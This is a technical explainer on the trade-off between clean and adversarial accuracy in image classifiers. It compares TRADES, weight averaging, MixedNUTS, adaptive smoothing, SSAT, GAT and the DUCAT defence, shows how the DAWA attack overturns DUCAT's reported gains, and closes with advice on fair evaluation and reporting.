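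A larger network can matter more than the exact value of β. At β = 1, a WRN-34-10 reached 88.64% accuracy on clean images and 49.14% under PGD. The ResNet-18 had similar robustness at β = 3, but its clean accuracy was almost five points lower.

The PGD figures are probably a few points too high. The WRN-34-10 that Zi and colleagues used as a teacher had the same clean accuracy as the β = 6 network, 84.92%, but scored 53.08% under AutoAttack, compared with 56.61% under PGD. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) addresses the same problem. The overestimate may also vary with β, which would change the shape of the curve.

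### Averaging the weights of two models

A defender who has both a standard and a robust version of a network can blend their weights:

θ = (1 − a) · θ_standard + a · θ_robust

The result is a single network of the original size. Varying a from 0 to 1 gives a range of candidate networks without further training, though each one needs its own test. This method differs from the weight averaging used against robust overfitting, which combines weights from a single training run.

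As Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) note in *MixedNUTS*, methods that mix weights generally require networks with the same architecture and initial weights. Two networks trained from different starting points may detect edges in different channels, so averaging their weights would blend unrelated filters. The natural candidates are therefore an ordinary network and a copy adversarially fine-tuned for a few epochs.

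Pan found that robust accuracy can collapse along such a path while the training loss barely changes, so a low training loss is not enough to choose a blend. A tester should attack several blends along the path, not only the two ends.

### Mixing the outputs of two classifiers

A mixed classifier runs a standard network and a robust one on the same image and combines their class probabilities:

p = (1 − α) · p_standard + α · p_robust

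An attacker can make the standard network give almost any answer, but this adds at most 1 − α to a wrong class. The robust network's answer still wins if its lead over every other class, multiplied by α, is larger than 1 − α. With α = 0.8, the lead has to exceed 0.25. Here is how that works for a picture of a cat:

| Image | Standard, cat / dog | Robust, cat / dog | Mixture, cat / dog |
|---|---|---|---|
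| Unaltered | 0.98 / 0.02 | 0.40 / 0.50 | 0.52 / 0.40 |
| Attacked | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.65 / 0.25 | 0.52 / 0.40 |

The robust network misclassifies the unaltered image with low confidence, so the standard network can correct the result. On the attacked image, the robust network favours the right class by too large a margin for the standard network to change the result. Mixing therefore depends on robust networks being more confident when they are right, even under attack, than when they are wrong. Bai and colleagues found this pattern in robust networks with various designs and training methods.

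*Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off* (2023) found that mixing the classifiers' probabilities works better than mixing their raw scores, which have no upper limit. A fixed mixture also worked better than mixtures that varied with the classifiers' gradients.

Adaptive smoothing adds a third network that sets α for each image (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, 2023). This network is a modified detector of adversarial examples, trained on attacks designed against the whole system. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that attackers bypassed the original detector by targeting it and the classifier together, and that such a detector may miss kinds of attack it wasn't trained on.

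MixedNUTS keeps α fixed and requires no training. It changes the two networks' confidence before mixing:

1. Give the standard network's chosen class a probability of 1. This makes it more decisive on clean images and does little extra harm under attack, when it is usually near certainty anyway.
2. Rescale the robust network's scores with a formula that has three adjustable numbers, so that confident answers become more confident and close contests count for less.
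3. Attack the robust network once on about 1,000 images and save its scores.
4. Use the saved scores to search for the three numbers and α, keeping a chosen share of the robust accuracy, such as 98.5%.

The attack took about an hour for CIFAR-100 on one graphics card, and the search took less than ten seconds on a laptop. A defender can change the balance by repeating only the search.

With the same standard and robust networks on CIFAR-100, the two methods gave:

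| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Robust network alone | 75.22% | 42.67% |
| MixedNUTS | 83.08% | 41.80% |
| Adaptive smoothing | 85.21% | 38.72% |

MixedNUTS is a better choice than the robust network alone unless attackers alter more than 90% of inputs. It beats adaptive smoothing if they alter more than 41%. The gains were smaller on ImageNet, where MixedNUTS made 12% fewer errors on clean images than the robust network.

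Both mixtures were tested with adaptive versions of AutoAttack, but the mixtures' designers built those attacks themselves. An independent test would be especially useful for MixedNUTS, because its first step has no gradient.

MixedNUTS has to run a second network at inference. Bai and colleagues report that this increases arithmetic by as little as 24.79%, which is possible when the standard network is much smaller than the robust one. If running time rose by the same proportion, the camera whose network takes 25 milliseconds per frame would need 31, just within its limit of 33. With two networks of equal size, it would need about 50 unless they could run in parallel.

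A buyer should also ask what one larger robust network could achieve with the same amount of computation. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, MixedNUTS offered better trade-offs between robustness and accuracy than TRADES, and enlarging the TRADES network to match the total size of MixedNUTS didn't help. But Bai and colleagues left the training schedule unchanged and suspect that it didn't suit the larger network, so the test doesn't rule out the gains from larger networks described earlier.

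### High clean accuracy and weaker robustness

A method can appear to escape the trade-off because the test attack is too weak or the dataset too easy. SSAT, a single-step method designed to avoid catastrophic overfitting, does well on clean images in Pan and Yao's benchmark, as does GAT:

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 50-step PGD | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
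|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 54.17% | 50.49% | 57.62% | 26.90% |
| GAT | 85.10% | 53.81% | 49.15% | 65.52% | 22.06% |
| SSAT | 84.80% | 51.46% | 38.33% | 66.79% | 18.83% |

On CIFAR-10, SSAT gains 2.4 points of clean accuracy but loses 12.2 points of robustness under AutoAttack. The loss seems to be 2.7 points when robustness is measured with PGD alone.

GAT's results on CIFAR-10 hold up under AutoAttack, but it balances accuracy and robustness less well on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, it gains 7.9 points on clean images and loses 4.8 under attack. On Tiny-ImageNet, its robust accuracy is only 11.33%, compared with 19.77% for PGD training. GAT may still be a reasonable choice where attacks are rare, but it doesn't remove the trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

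### Dummy classes and the DAWA attack

Wang and colleagues claimed a much larger improvement. They argued that the trade-off arises because adversarial training forces the network to put clean and attacked images in the same class, and proposed giving attacked images separate classes.

The DUCAT method doubles the number of outputs by adding a dummy for each class. A CIFAR-10 network, which has ten classes, gets a "dummy cat" output as well as "cat", for example. During the last part of training, a clean cat image has a target of 0.75 for "cat" and 0.25 for "dummy cat", while an attacked one has a target of 1 for "dummy cat". When the network is in use, the software converts every dummy answer back to the original class, so "dummy cat" counts as a correct answer for a cat.

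DUCAT increased the time per training epoch by an average of 12.9% and added almost no overhead at inference. Combined with PGD training on a ResNet-18, it raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 88.81% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 58.61%.

AutoAttack is a poor test of this defence because it is designed to make any output exceed "cat", and "dummy cat" is the easiest to raise. Suppose an attack changes the scores to 3 for "cat", 6 for "dummy cat" and 4 for "dog". This meets the attack's goal, but the software converts "dummy cat" back to "cat". A successful attack has to raise "dog" above both cat outputs.

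DAWA, which Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, lowers both outputs together. It adds the loss for the true class, with weight w, to the loss for its dummy class, with weight 1 − w, where

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−c · (z_true − z_dummy)))

Here z stands for the scores and c controls how strongly the attack weights the higher one. With c = 2 and scores of 5 for "cat" and 4 for "dummy cat", the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If the "dummy cat" score becomes the higher one, most of the weight moves to it.

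| Network with DUCAT | Clean | AutoAttack | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 88.81% | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
| CIFAR-10, MART training | 80.65% | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD training | 70.71% | 25.20% | 16.56% | 10.55% |

MART is a variant of TRADES that treats misclassified images separately. On the main CIFAR-10 network, just three steps of DAWA lowered accuracy more than AutoAttack did.

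DUCAT therefore gains 5.9 points of clean accuracy over PGD training and loses at least 17 points of robust accuracy. TRADES may offer a better trade-off. With β at 0.2, it reached 89.56% accuracy on clean images and 37.71% under PGD on the same type of network, though its accuracy under AutoAttack would be lower.

Wang and colleagues considered an informed attacker, but assumed that the attacker would not know which dummy class belongs to which real one, because that pairing is outside the network. This secrecy is weak because, as they concede, an attacker could work out the pairs by querying the system. The training targets should make this easy, since "dummy cat" will often have the second-highest score on a clean cat image. They also tried attacks aimed at a randomly chosen class, but with only ten steps and one target per image.

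In an early experiment, training clean images entirely on the real classes and attacked images entirely on the dummy ones gave high accuracy under ten-step PGD, but accuracy collapsed under AutoAttack. The softer targets prevented that collapse but left the same weakness, which a better attack could exploit.

### Reporting a balance

Clean and robust accuracy measured at a single setting can't show whether a new method is better than an old one or only trades some of one accuracy for the other. For a fair comparison, researchers should train both methods at several settings, with several seeds, and compare robust accuracy at equal clean accuracy. They should choose the preferred setting on held-out images, because choosing it on the test set makes the result look better than it is.

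Averaging clean and robust accuracy hides the trade-off between them. Wang and colleagues rank methods partly by this mean, which is the same as assuming that attackers alter half of all inputs. On this measure, DUCAT scored 73.71 and PGD training scored 64.83. Using the DAWA result lowers DUCAT's score to 59.17.

Every setting of the defence should be evaluated with AutoAttack at the same perturbation budget, and also with an adaptive attack if the defence changes the outputs or gradients. Otherwise, part of the trade-off curve may reflect differences in the attacks. The adaptive attack should be retuned for each setting, since one tuned for a single network may work less well on another.

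**Accuracy per class.** An average robust accuracy of 50% over ten classes could mean 54% for nine of them and 14% for the tenth, which is unacceptable if the tenth is the one attackers care about. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, enough to measure each class's accuracy to within about plus or minus three points. CIFAR-100 has only 100 per class, so differences of less than about ten points between classes may be due to chance.

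A five-point TRADES curve takes five training runs. If each run takes two hours, as PGD training does in Pan and Yao's benchmark, the curve takes about ten hours on one graphics card, before any testing. MixedNUTS can produce its curve from two existing networks and one saved attack, although each chosen setting still needs a full test. It also runs a second network on every image it classifies. A report should give the training, tuning and testing time for the whole curve, and the inference time for each point on it.
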